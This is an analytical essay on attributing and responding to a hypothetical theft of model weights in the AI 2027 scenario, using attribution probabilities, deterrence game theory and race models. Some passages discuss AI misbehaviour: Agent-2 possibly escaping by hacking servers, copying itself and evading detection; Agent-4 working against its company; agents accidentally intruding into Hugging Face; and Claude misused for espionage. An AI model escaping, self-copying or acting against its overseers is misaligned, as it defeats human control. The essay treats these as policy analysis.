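Clues that point to one country are much stronger evidence than signs of skill, provided that nobody planted them. Rid and Buchanan call working hours easy to fake, and say a sophisticated false flag could fake a program's language settings and slang relatively easily. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in a spying tool, including a rude phrase used as the name of an encryption key, which they thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to choose. A Spanish speaker probably did choose it, but a determined impostor could have asked one for advice.

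Suppose that investigators at OpenBrain find traces that point to China, such as Chinese-language settings and a server that Chinese hackers have used before. Start from the figures above, after the signs of a state operation, and consider three cases:

- No false flags. China leaves such traces 60% of the time. If anyone else is the thief, the investigators find them by coincidence 2% of the time.
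- Russia frames China. As before, except that Russia plants such traces in 30% of its thefts.
- Russia frames China, and China is careful. As in the previous case, except that China leaves traces only 20% of the time.

| Suspect | Before the traces | No false flags | Russia frames China | Russia frames China, and China is careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 77% | 99% | 90% | 75% |
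| Russia | 16% | 0.7% | 10% | 24% |
| Other states | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Non-states | 1% | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last column, finding Chinese traces makes China slightly less likely to be the thief. A careful Chinese service would seldom leave them, so their presence is slight evidence of a frame-up. This happens when investigators think Russia is somewhat more likely to plant clues than China is to slip up, even if they don't think Russia usually plants them.

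This case is deliberately difficult for the investigators. Planting convincing false clues takes effort, and a thief with two hours might prefer to spend it on the theft. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* that people can fake digital records, but disguising an attack completely is hard. A false flag would also have to fool intelligence agencies that can gather evidence well beyond OpenBrain's machines.

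A report from someone inside DeepCent, for example, would be much harder for Russia to fake. If such a report were ten times as likely under Chinese responsibility as under anyone else's, it would raise the probability that China was responsible from 75% to about 97%. Even then, the informant might know only that DeepCent was running Agent-2, and China could have bought its copy from the thief.

### Why a government might say nothing

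A government that has decided who was responsible may still not say so publicly. Edwards and colleagues model the choice as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is vulnerable if the victim's blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can strike back or because exposure would embarrass the attacker at a bad moment. The victim either knows whether the attacker is vulnerable or has to guess.

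The attack has already cost the victim something, and it can't undo that. What it can still affect is the following:

- If it stays silent, it pays a cost of inaction, such as public anger. This is N for a victim that knows and a smaller n for one that doesn't, since people are more forgiving of ignorance.
- If it blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g.
- If it blames an attacker that it can't hurt, it pays a cost, such as looking weak or provoking retaliation. This is c for a victim that knows and a larger C for one that doesn't.

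A victim that knows will always blame a vulnerable attacker. It will blame an invulnerable one only if N is greater than c, so silence can be the sensible choice even for a victim that is certain who did it. A victim that doesn't know should blame the suspect when v, its estimate of the chance that the suspect is vulnerable, satisfies

v > (C − n) / (g + C).

With C = 6, g = 4 and n = 1 (also invented values), the victim should accuse the suspect publicly if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the suspect is vulnerable. If the story leaks and public anger raises n to 4, the threshold drops to 20%.

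This matters a lot for stolen weights, because the public would not see the theft, so n and N would stay close to zero until somebody leaked the news. Edwards and colleagues note that Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had bombed its unfinished nuclear facility, let alone blame Israel, since it had no good response and an accusation would have made that obvious. They contrast this with 2016, when the world could read the emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee. Public pressure grew, and the United States blamed Russia even though President Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

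China in *AI 2027* looks close to invulnerable, since the American cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage, so the model fits the absence of any public accusation in the story. It fits the sabotage less well, because it treats blaming the attacker and striking back as a single move. Governments can and do take one step without the other, and in the story the President strikes back quietly, without publicly accusing China.

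Naming the culprit can also expose how the victim found out. Edwards and colleagues include this risk in c, and Rid and Buchanan say officials often keep quiet because of it. If the best evidence against China came from one of the Americans' handful of sources at DeepCent, a detailed public accusation might get that person caught. The atomic spy Theodore Hall was never tried, partly to protect Venona. Publicity also ends the chance to watch an intruder who thinks nobody has noticed. The Spanish-language spies dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky publishing its report on them.

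*Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (War on the Rocks, 2016), by the political scientists Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski, looks mainly at when attackers claim credit. It argues that they do so when they want to frighten someone into changing course. A spy needs no cooperation from the victim and could lose access by announcing the theft, so investigators of a stolen model shouldn't expect the thief to claim credit.

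Poznansky and Perkoski discuss the idea that rivals sometimes collude in keeping a secret. If an attacker privately tells the victim who it is, the victim can publicly claim not to know and avoid pressure to retaliate. They are writing about coercion rather than theft, but a President who wanted to avoid a crisis over Taiwan could also feign ignorance, even without a message from Beijing. In either case, outsiders could not tell whether the government had no suspect or had known the culprit for months.

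Doubt about the culprit can also weaken a government's public accusation. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski says Russia benefited from the uncertainty over its role in the 2016 election, because someone could always suggest the culprit was "some guy in his basement". He thinks it may take another 30 or 40 years to learn what states are doing to each other's networks.

A government also has good reasons to accuse a state publicly. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts improve on it, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. The benefit to other victims could be large in the case of stolen weights, because an intelligence service that got into OpenBrain may well be inside its competitors, who could search for the same traces. A government could get some of this benefit by briefing those companies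 in secret, but it would then find it harder to persuade allies or its own public, which it might need to do before it could impose sanctions.

Accusations are more credible when they include details. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, mentioned a destructive attack on the Saudi state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, said that Iran was making a concerted effort to use cyberspace to its advantage. The press took this as an accusation, but he offered no evidence. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers named people, victims and dates, but contained less forensic detail than a report on the same army unit that Mandiant had published 15 months earlier.

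### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have recently had to make such judgements about their own cases. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in its service in mid-September 2025 and published its findings about two months later, on November 13, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

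Anthropic published little that outsiders could check. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage, in which the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners did publish such traces. A consultant quoted by The Stack also complained that the report gave no "attribution hint". China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking, according to a New York Times report cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

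Most of the criticism concerned the missing traces and Anthropic's claims about how much of the work the AI had done. It gives no particular reason to think that anyone other than China was responsible, and Anthropic may have had good evidence that it chose not to share, but readers had to take the attribution on trust. The hackers also used common open-source tools, which do little to identify anyone. Anthropic presumably knew more than most victims would, because the group worked through Anthropic's own service and left a record there. Thieves running copied weights on their own computers would not leave Anthropic such a record.

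American companies have offered more detail about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations on their own platforms. It also used the episode to argue for restrictions on advanced chip exports to China, which it already supported.

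Naming the culprit doesn't seem to have achieved much by itself. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still doing it. In the terms of Edwards and colleagues' game, DeepSeek was not very vulnerable to blame. Accusing it also carried little risk, because a company is unlikely to start a war by accusing a competitor of breaking its terms of service. A President who accuses Beijing of stealing America's most valuable technology runs a much larger risk of war, so companies' readiness to accuse others of distillation is weak evidence that a government would accuse a state of stealing weights.

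Hugging Face had the technical evidence from the July 2026 intrusion into its systems but could not identify who was responsible. OpenAI revealed that its own agents had caused the intrusion by accident, so neither a foreign intelligence service nor a criminal gang was behind it.

An investigator's list of suspects may not include the real culprit. In the calculation above, a suspect whose probability starts at zero stays at zero, however well it fits the evidence. Edwards and colleagues warn that an accident or a third party can bring two states into conflict if the victim blames the wrong one. There is no sign in the published accounts that anyone nearly retaliated over the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI quickly admitted responsibility, but the intrusion would have been much harder to explain if no one had.

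Capable AI agents also make an attacker's skill weaker evidence of who they are. Suppose criminals with good agents could often pass for a state, so that state-grade skill was only twice as likely from a state as from anyone else, instead of nine times as likely. Seeing such skill would then raise the probability that China was responsible from 70% to about 74%, and the probability of a non-state thief would be 5% instead of 1%.

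Agent-2 is also a possible suspect in *AI 2027*. In January, a month before the theft, OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to, it might be able to hack into other servers, install copies of itself there and evade detection. An unexplained transfer of its weights the following month could look like such an escape. If the analysts had given an escape a 5% chance at the start, reduced the other suspects' chances in proportion, and assumed that Agent-2 would look as skilled as a state, the signs of a state-level operation would leave Agent-2 at about 5% and China at about 73%. Investigators could then try to tell the two apart by finding out where the data went, which the President would want to know before ordering an attack on DeepCent.

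## How a hidden or unattributed theft would change retaliation and crisis

In *AI 2027*, the steps the Americans take after the theft depend on knowing different things, and the President would take some of them even if he had never heard of the theft. They look like a single reaction because the Americans notice the theft and blame China so quickly.

### What each step requires

The White House could add military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team without knowing who stole Agent-2. Their first task is to prevent another theft, and that task would be just as urgent if the thief were Russia or a criminal gang.

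The President authorises the cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft, so his government must first decide who was responsible. That judgement can stay private, because he doesn't have to persuade anyone outside his government before giving a secret order.

The military moves around Taiwan also depend on knowing who stole the model. Both countries reposition forces to show that they are serious, which makes little sense unless each knows what the dispute is about. If nobody had noticed the theft, these moves would probably not have happened in February, but a crisis over Taiwan could still have come later. In mid-2026 members of the Chinese Communist Party are already discussing a blockade or an invasion to neutralise the West's advantage in chips. In August Chinese hawks urge action because the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

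Other events would happen even if Washington did not know about the theft. DeepCent would still get Agent-2 running. The White House takes harsher measures in August, including asking for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, mainly because it is alarmed by how fast AI is improving.

The table reruns these steps for each of the four situations. The entries are judgements about how the story would go, not forecasts.

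| Step | Hidden theft | Unattributed theft | Privately attributed theft | Publicly attributed theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage of DeepCent in February | No | Only if the President acts on suspicion | Yes | Yes |
| Forces move around Taiwan in February | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, with the public watching |
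| DeepCent uses Agent-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allies impose sanctions | No | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Pentagon plans attacks on Chinese data centres in August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps sooner |

The story matches the column for a privately attributed theft. Going by the poll behind Dean's forecast, the February events have slightly less than a 50% chance of happening, even before accounting for attribution.

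A public accusation would make the situation in the story more dangerous. The cyberattacks on DeepCent do no serious immediate damage, but the President can stop there because he has accused nobody. If he had accused China on television, Congress and the public would want to know what he had done about it. He could not point to a secret operation that had failed. Visible responses, such as sanctions or a larger military deployment, are also the ones Beijing would find hardest to ignore.

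DeepCent may not recognise secret retaliation as punishment. If its engineers think they have an ordinary bug, they will not conclude that stealing models is a bad idea. To deter the next theft, the Americans would have to let Beijing know privately what they had done and why.

### Punishing one suspect among several

In the early 2000s intruders took Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter from secure American networks. The United States did not retaliate for these thefts, later known as Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* says this was because attribution was difficult.

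In another case, the United States nearly acted against the wrong party. In 1998 the Defense Department discovered intruders taking sensitive data from military computers. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq, where the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

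Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this case to introduce a mathematical model of deterrence when the victim can't be sure who attacked it. The model has one defender and several potential attackers, and it works as follows:

1. One of the potential attackers gets an opportunity and decides whether to attack. It gains from attacking but loses if the defender retaliates against it.
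2. The defender does not see what happened. It receives a noisy signal, which makes some explanations likelier than others. For stolen weights, the signal would be the alarms, logs and intelligence reports.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It gains something by hitting the guilty attacker and pays an extra cost if it hits an innocent one.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

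- A false alarm is an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be after its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate Russians.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender misses. While the Stuxnet software was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people.
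- A misidentification is an attack that the defender blames on the wrong party, as in 1998.

A simplified version of the defender's choice shows how the argument goes. Let p be the probability that a suspect is guilty, y the gain from punishing a guilty suspect and w the cost of punishing an innocent one. The defender should retaliate when

p > w / (y + w).

If w is three times y, the defender needs to be more than 75% sure who stole the model before retaliating. In the previous section's example, the analysts put the probability at 77% for China, 16% for Russia and 7% for everyone else. China's 77% is just above the threshold, so a President who used it would retaliate against China.

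If Russia tripled its attempts to steal American models, and the analysts knew this, the same evidence would point to China with a probability of only 58%, and to Russia with 37%. Neither reaches 75%, so the President would do nothing. Russia's extra attempts would therefore make China less likely to face retaliation, which would give China more reason to steal.

The main new idea in the paper by Baliga and colleagues is that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others also become more aggressive. They prove that the process still settles on a single outcome, in which everyone attacks more often than before. One consequence is that the United States can't deter China and Russia separately. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three researchers warn that concentrating on those two countries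 tempts other adversaries to attack and makes retaliation against the wrong party more likely.

In the model, aggressive attackers are also more attractive to impersonate, as are those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to American authorities, and North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In *AI 2027*, the obvious country to impersonate is China.

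### When better attribution weakens deterrence

It seems natural that any improvement in attribution would help. Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements do and others backfire.

Three changes in detection and attribution strengthen deterrence. The defender can detect more attacks without changing how well investigators tell the suspects apart, have fewer false alarms, or miss attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. The last helps because a wrong accusation does not deter the real thief and makes every accusation less reliable.

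Detecting more attacks can do harm if the attackers are hard to identify. Suppose monitors catch 40 of 100 thefts of model weights, and China carried out 31 of those 40. After each alarm the President is 77.5% sure that China is responsible, and retaliates. OpenBrain then installs a better monitor that also catches 20 stealthier thefts, 10 of them Chinese, and investigators can't tell these from the original 40. China is now responsible for 41 of the 60 detected thefts, or 68%, which is below the President's threshold for retaliating, so the retaliation stops.

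Searching for conclusive proof can have the same effect. Suppose the evidence always leaves the President 77% sure that China is responsible, so he retaliates every time. A new forensic method then finds conclusive proof in 40% of Chinese thefts and never in anyone else's. When it finds proof, he is certain and retaliates. When it doesn't, his confidence drops to 67% and he does not retaliate. China now faces retaliation for only 40% of its detected thefts, down from all of them.

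In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) discuss the theft of plans for a fighter jet, in a case where the trail leads to China but others could easily have laid it. The President in this example never punishes an innocent country. He could partly secure both this benefit and deterrence by announcing in advance that he would retaliate on less than conclusive evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that such a commitment improves deterrence, but that the best policy may involve less retaliation after attacks with especially ambiguous origins.

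In an AI race, unlike in the paper's setting, an attacker's payoff depends on whether others attack, since a stolen frontier model is worth less to China if Russia has one too.

The other difference is more serious. Slowing DeepCent benefits the United States even if China is innocent. If that benefit is s, it reduces the cost of hitting the wrong party and adds to the gain from hitting the right one, so the threshold becomes

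p > (w − s) / (y + w).

If w is 3 and y and s are both 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The President would now sabotage DeepCent on the 58% suspicion that was too weak before. The threat of sabotage would also do less to deter China from stealing, because China could expect to be sabotaged whether or not it stole.

According to Baliga and colleagues, a defender always benefits from gaining a means of retaliation more destructive than any it already has, but gaining a milder one can undermine deterrence. This is presumably because the defender would then use the milder response in cases where it would otherwise have used a stronger one. A cyberattack that Beijing expects to survive looks like such a milder response.

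### When both governments keep quiet

The political scientist Austin Carson gives a reason to think a detected theft might cause less trouble than the story suggests. In *Secret Wars* (2018), he examines why states that discover a rival secretly sending forces into another country's war so often help to keep it secret.

His best-known example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots disguised as Chinese or North Koreans flew combat missions against American aircraft. American intelligence knew, but the US government did not tell the public. Carson gives two explanations. If the public had known that Russians were killing American airmen, hawks would have demanded a wider war. Keeping quiet also let each government show the other that it wanted to keep the war limited, without having to respond in public to what it could see the other doing.

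A President who knew that China had stolen Agent-2 could likewise tighten OpenBrain's security, sabotage DeepCent and say nothing. Beijing could also keep quiet about the sabotage. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, apart from the military moves, which other countries would notice and ask about.

The silence would probably be less stable than it was in Korea, partly because a private company would also know the secret. OpenBrain's staff, its investors and perhaps its competitors would hear of the theft, and any of them could leak the news. In Korea, governments had much tighter control over what their pilots said.

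American silence can also mean two things. The Americans may not know about the theft, in which case China has good reason to steal the next model. Or they may know and want to avoid a crisis, in which case they have to make clear to China that they know, through a private message or an action that Beijing could not mistake, or it will steal the next model anyway. A tacit understanding therefore needs detection, private attribution and some communication, all of which are missing when a theft stays hidden.

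Silence about the Soviet intervention in Korea limited the harm because the pilots stayed over a small area, but silence about the theft of Agent-2 would not limit what DeepCent did with the model. As AI progress accelerated, an American President might decide that he could no longer keep quiet.

### Learning of it months later

Suppose nobody notices the theft in February, and in August a defector tells the CIA that DeepCent has been running Agent-2 for six months.

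News of the theft would arrive at a much worse time in August than in February. By August the White House is as grim as it was in the worst part of the Cold War, and defence officials are wondering whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless. They would learn that their own lead was much shorter than they had believed. The President's main response to a theft in February was a cyberattack, but in August the Pentagon is drawing up a plan to bomb data centres.

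The Americans would also have to ask what else they had missed. Suppose their analysts had put the chance that OpenBrain's security was good at 70% and the chance that it was bad at 30%. Suppose also that a spy had a 10% chance of taking any given model unnoticed if security was good, and a 60% chance if it was bad. Before discovering the Agent-2 theft, the analysts would have put the chance that China had taken Agent-3 at 25%. Learning that the Agent-2 theft had gone unnoticed for six months would raise the chance of bad security to 72%, and the chance that Agent-3 had been stolen too to 46%. The President would have to decide how to respond to the known theft while believing that a second was nearly as likely as not.

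China would know that a late discovery was dangerous, and this could affect its behaviour in the meantime. It might hurry to turn the stolen model into some lasting advantage before the Americans found out. It might also reveal the model itself, at a moment of its choosing, to convince Washington that an attack would come too late. (That would make sense only if Beijing thought that the Americans were about to attack.)

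The American response to Soviet atomic espionage gives some reason to think that discovering a theft late would not lead to war. In 1949, investigators identified Klaus Fuchs as a spy and the Soviets tested their first bomb, but the United States raced harder to regain its lead rather than attack. In January 1950, days after Fuchs confessed, President Truman announced that the country would develop a hydrogen bomb, though that decision owed more to the Soviet test than to Fuchs.

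This comparison is only partly reassuring. Truman had years to react, and a few bombs were not about to make the Soviet Union invincible. In *AI 2027*, officials fear that a few months could decide everything, and people who believe this have a stronger motive to strike early.

A government can prepare for the shock of discovering a theft late. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include crisis playbooks for attacks that are faster, more autonomous and harder to attribute, and exercises that include AI agents. A plan for learning of a theft six months afterwards would fit well with these, and might be more useful than another plan for a theft that is detected immediately.

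### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that states can keep one another from racing in AI by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

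Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has two things to fear if a rival is about to build AI that far surpasses people. The rival could control it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A state facing this threat would rather disable the project than wait. Its options escalate from spying to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and physical attacks on data centres. Since every leading state could do this to the others, none can expect to race ahead without interference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think leading states are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

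The threat of sabotage works only if a state can see how advanced its rival is. A state won't sabotage a bid for dominance it doesn't notice, and if it can't tell how far its rival has progressed, it may attack too late or without cause.

A hidden theft leaves the US knowing less than China about where each side stands. China has a copy of Agent-2, so it knows how good OpenBrain's models are. The US judges DeepCent by DeepCent's own models and thinks it is months behind, so it sees no reason to sabotage the company, even if DeepCent is close to the point at which the US would have acted. When the US finds out, DeepCent's progress will look like a sudden dash, although it has been under way since February.

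The theft could also calm the situation by giving China less reason to sabotage OpenBrain. MAIM is meant to stop one state from getting far ahead, and a state that can copy its rival's best model is in less danger of falling far behind.

Attacks on AI projects would also have to work, and in the story the American cyberattacks achieve little. The scenario's writers assumed that sabotage would roughly cancel out between the two sides. One of them has since said they were quite uncertain about this, and that MAIM could slow both projects a great deal if attacking proved easier than defending.

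### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for reporting AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on September 25. "SI" stands for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council confirmed a channel for "AI incidents" the next day. The two governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

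They agreed on this about two weeks after the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, in unusually blunt terms, of distilling American models, as Moon (2026) reports in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. So a public accusation of copying doesn't have to end talks about AI safety, although accusing an intelligence service of stealing a secret model would be much more serious.

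Few details of the US-China AI dialogue have been published. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The next round is set for November 27, and the two countries are preparing for it through their trade talks, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. That could be a weakness in a crisis over a theft, since a government that breaks off trade talks in protest might end the AI dialogue too.

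The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mostly with accidents. Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other online systems without permission. Before the two governments could report such incidents, he says, they would have to require their companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally shutting down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks.

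A theft of weights is a deliberate act that causes no immediate physical harm, so it would probably fall outside a channel designed along these lines. The thief would not report it, and the victim would learn little by asking. If, for example, China would always deny the theft when innocent and would deny it 95% of the time when guilty, a denial would lower the Americans' suspicion only from 77% to 76%.

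The channel would be more useful when the culprit is not a state. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a prompt warning could keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. If Agent-2 escaped, the Americans could likewise warn China that a copy might be on its servers. A Chinese offer to help find it would be more informative than a denial, because the Americans could check the result. But the warning would reveal a good deal to China about OpenBrain's security, and Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

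A President who wanted Beijing to know he had detected a theft, without telling the public, could also send that message over a direct line. Embassies and intelligence services can already do this, but a line whose staff understood AI would make it easier to specify which model China had taken and what the United States would do if it took another.

The two governments have made one agreement that bears directly on mistaken retaliation. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A government that automated its response to cyberattacks could punish the wrong country before any analyst had asked who was responsible. Bessent's description covers "major military actions", which may leave out sabotage like that against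 DeepCent.

A hidden theft could keep the channel from working even for accidents. If DeepCent's stolen copy of Agent-2 got loose and started breaking into American systems, Chinese officials would have to choose between a useful warning, which would reveal that they had the model, and a vague one or none. Without a useful warning, the Americans, who know Agent-2 best and could help most, would not know that the loose model was a copy of theirs.

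## How a hidden theft would change the race between the two projects

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent gets most of the benefit of stealing Agent-2 whether or not anyone notices. It is about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft and about two months behind in August. But if the Americans missed the theft, they would have less reason to protect OpenBrain's next models and would keep planning as if they were still six months ahead.

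### Security after an unnoticed theft

In the story, the February alarm brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain, and China does not obtain later models. In Dean's forecast, the theft prompts OpenBrain to aim for protection that should stop a state's standard operations, and a top-priority government effort then takes about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. Dean attributes the government's involvement to both the theft and the growing value of the AI itself.

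Without the alarm, the government would still have the second reason, so better security would probably still come, but later. The President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract before the theft. In August the White House, alarmed by the pace of progress, orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further. If we guess that the serious effort would have started then, a 12-month programme would end in August 2028, eight months after AI far surpasses people in the story.

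OpenBrain might also have tightened its limits on outgoing data in January without any prompting, because it worried about theft. Closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres slows its progress relatively little, according to the footnote on Agent-3's security. However, companies often put off even easy precautions until something goes wrong.

Dean expects China to be fairly relaxed about its own research secrets until it steals the weights, then to separate its researchers into small groups and watch them closely for fear of sabotage. If the theft were hidden, China would have less reason to fear sabotage but a bigger secret to keep, so it would probably do much the same. That would make it harder for American spies to find out what DeepCent was running. But the sudden lockdown would also be a clue to the theft, if anyone in Washington wondered what had changed.

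### Stealing each new model

An intelligence service that nobody has noticed can come back, probably against much the same defences. To see what that is worth, look at how the gap between the two projects grows after February. DeepCent is two months behind in August, six months after the theft, and three months behind in November, nine months after it. So the gap grows by roughly a month for every three months that pass:

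gap = months since the last theft / 3.

DeepCent also needs a few weeks to get a stolen model running well. If China also stole Agent-3 in April, the gap in October would be about two months, compared with 2.7 months with only Agent-2, a gain of less than a month. If China stole Agent-4 in September, the formula gives an October gap of about ten days, and most of the real delay would be the time DeepCent needed to set the model up.

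By this estimate, only the latest theft matters much, because the advantage from each new copy replaces the advantage from the previous one. A service with hidden access would therefore value that access most in the autumn, when OpenBrain's newest model is far better than any earlier model.

### Spending a lead that is no longer there

A project that is ahead can use some of its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. If OpenBrain is willing to use half its lead this way and thinks it is six months ahead, it pauses for three months. If it is really three months ahead, the two projects end up level, and if it is really two months ahead, DeepCent overtakes it during the pause. If OpenBrain had known that its lead was two months, it would have paused for one.

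In general, if the leader believes its lead is B months, its true lead is T, and it spends a fraction f of what it believes it has, the pause uses up the whole lead when

f > T / B.

With B at six months and T at two, any leader that spends more than a third of its supposed lead will fall behind.

A two-month lead gives OpenBrain two months of spare time only if DeepCent covers the remaining ground as fast as OpenBrain did. In the story, DeepCent is working at half OpenBrain's pace in August, though the growth of the gap suggests something closer to two thirds. The slower DeepCent is, the longer it would take to catch up if OpenBrain stopped.

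| DeepCent's pace compared with OpenBrain's | Time to draw level, true lead of 2 months | Time to draw level, believed lead of 6 months | Half the believed time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 2 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Two thirds | 3 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |

If OpenBrain paused for three months and DeepCent worked at half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would still be slightly behind at the end, so OpenBrain could survive the mistake. But if OpenBrain's planners knew that DeepCent was slow, they would count on 12 months and feel free to use six of them. In every row, they really have less than half the time they think they have.

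Six months is also a cautious estimate of the lead the Americans would believe they had by October. Without the theft, DeepCent would have kept falling further behind after February. If the gap kept growing by one month every three months, the Americans would believe they were almost nine months ahead by October.

It is unclear how Washington would correct this belief. Outside fiction, most estimates of the gap are based on released models. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), a Georgetown University researcher's testimony to a congressional commission, puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026), Stanford University found that the best American model in March 2026 scored only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one. A stolen copy that never left a Chinese data centre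 would not affect either figure.

### The vote in October 2027

The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a decision like this. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In October, the researchers ask a committee of company and government representatives to stop using Agent-4. Opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is "just two months behind". In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

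So the decision-makers have the right figure for the gap. It matches the one in the August chapter, where the narrator describes the race from the Chinese side. The main text does not explain how they know it, but a government that knew China had taken Agent-2 in February could work it out by starting from a DeepCent equipped with Agent-2 and allowing for China's smaller supply of chips.

If the theft had stayed hidden, the researchers' opponents would have lost one of their two arguments, because a three-month pause looks acceptable to someone who thinks China is six to nine months behind. If two of the six members who voted to continue had changed their minds for this reason, the committee would have voted 6–4 against continuing. In AI Futures Project's summary of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned (it has goals its makers did not intend) and shuts it down.

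A hidden theft could therefore lead the Americans to make the more careful decision because they underestimated the risk of falling behind. But if DeepCent used the pause to overtake OpenBrain and was no more careful than OpenBrain had been, the pause would have achieved little. In the story, China has lost its last spy by August, so DeepCent might not know that OpenBrain had stopped.

The events of November give reason to doubt that a larger lead would have made the Americans more careful. By then DeepCent is three months behind and the gap is growing, and China's General Secretary offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. In August, too, officials choose to extend America's lead rather than sign a treaty. Even if this government learned that it was nine months ahead, it might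 use none of that time for safety work.

The slowdown example therefore assumes a leader who wants to slow down and would do so if not for the fear of losing the race. Some of the committee's members may fit that description, but the President in November does not.

### Race models and what rivals know

Several researchers have used game theory to ask how knowledge of a rival's progress affects risk. The best-known attempt is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Their model works as follows:

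1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between zero and some maximum, m.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (none) and 1 (full).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
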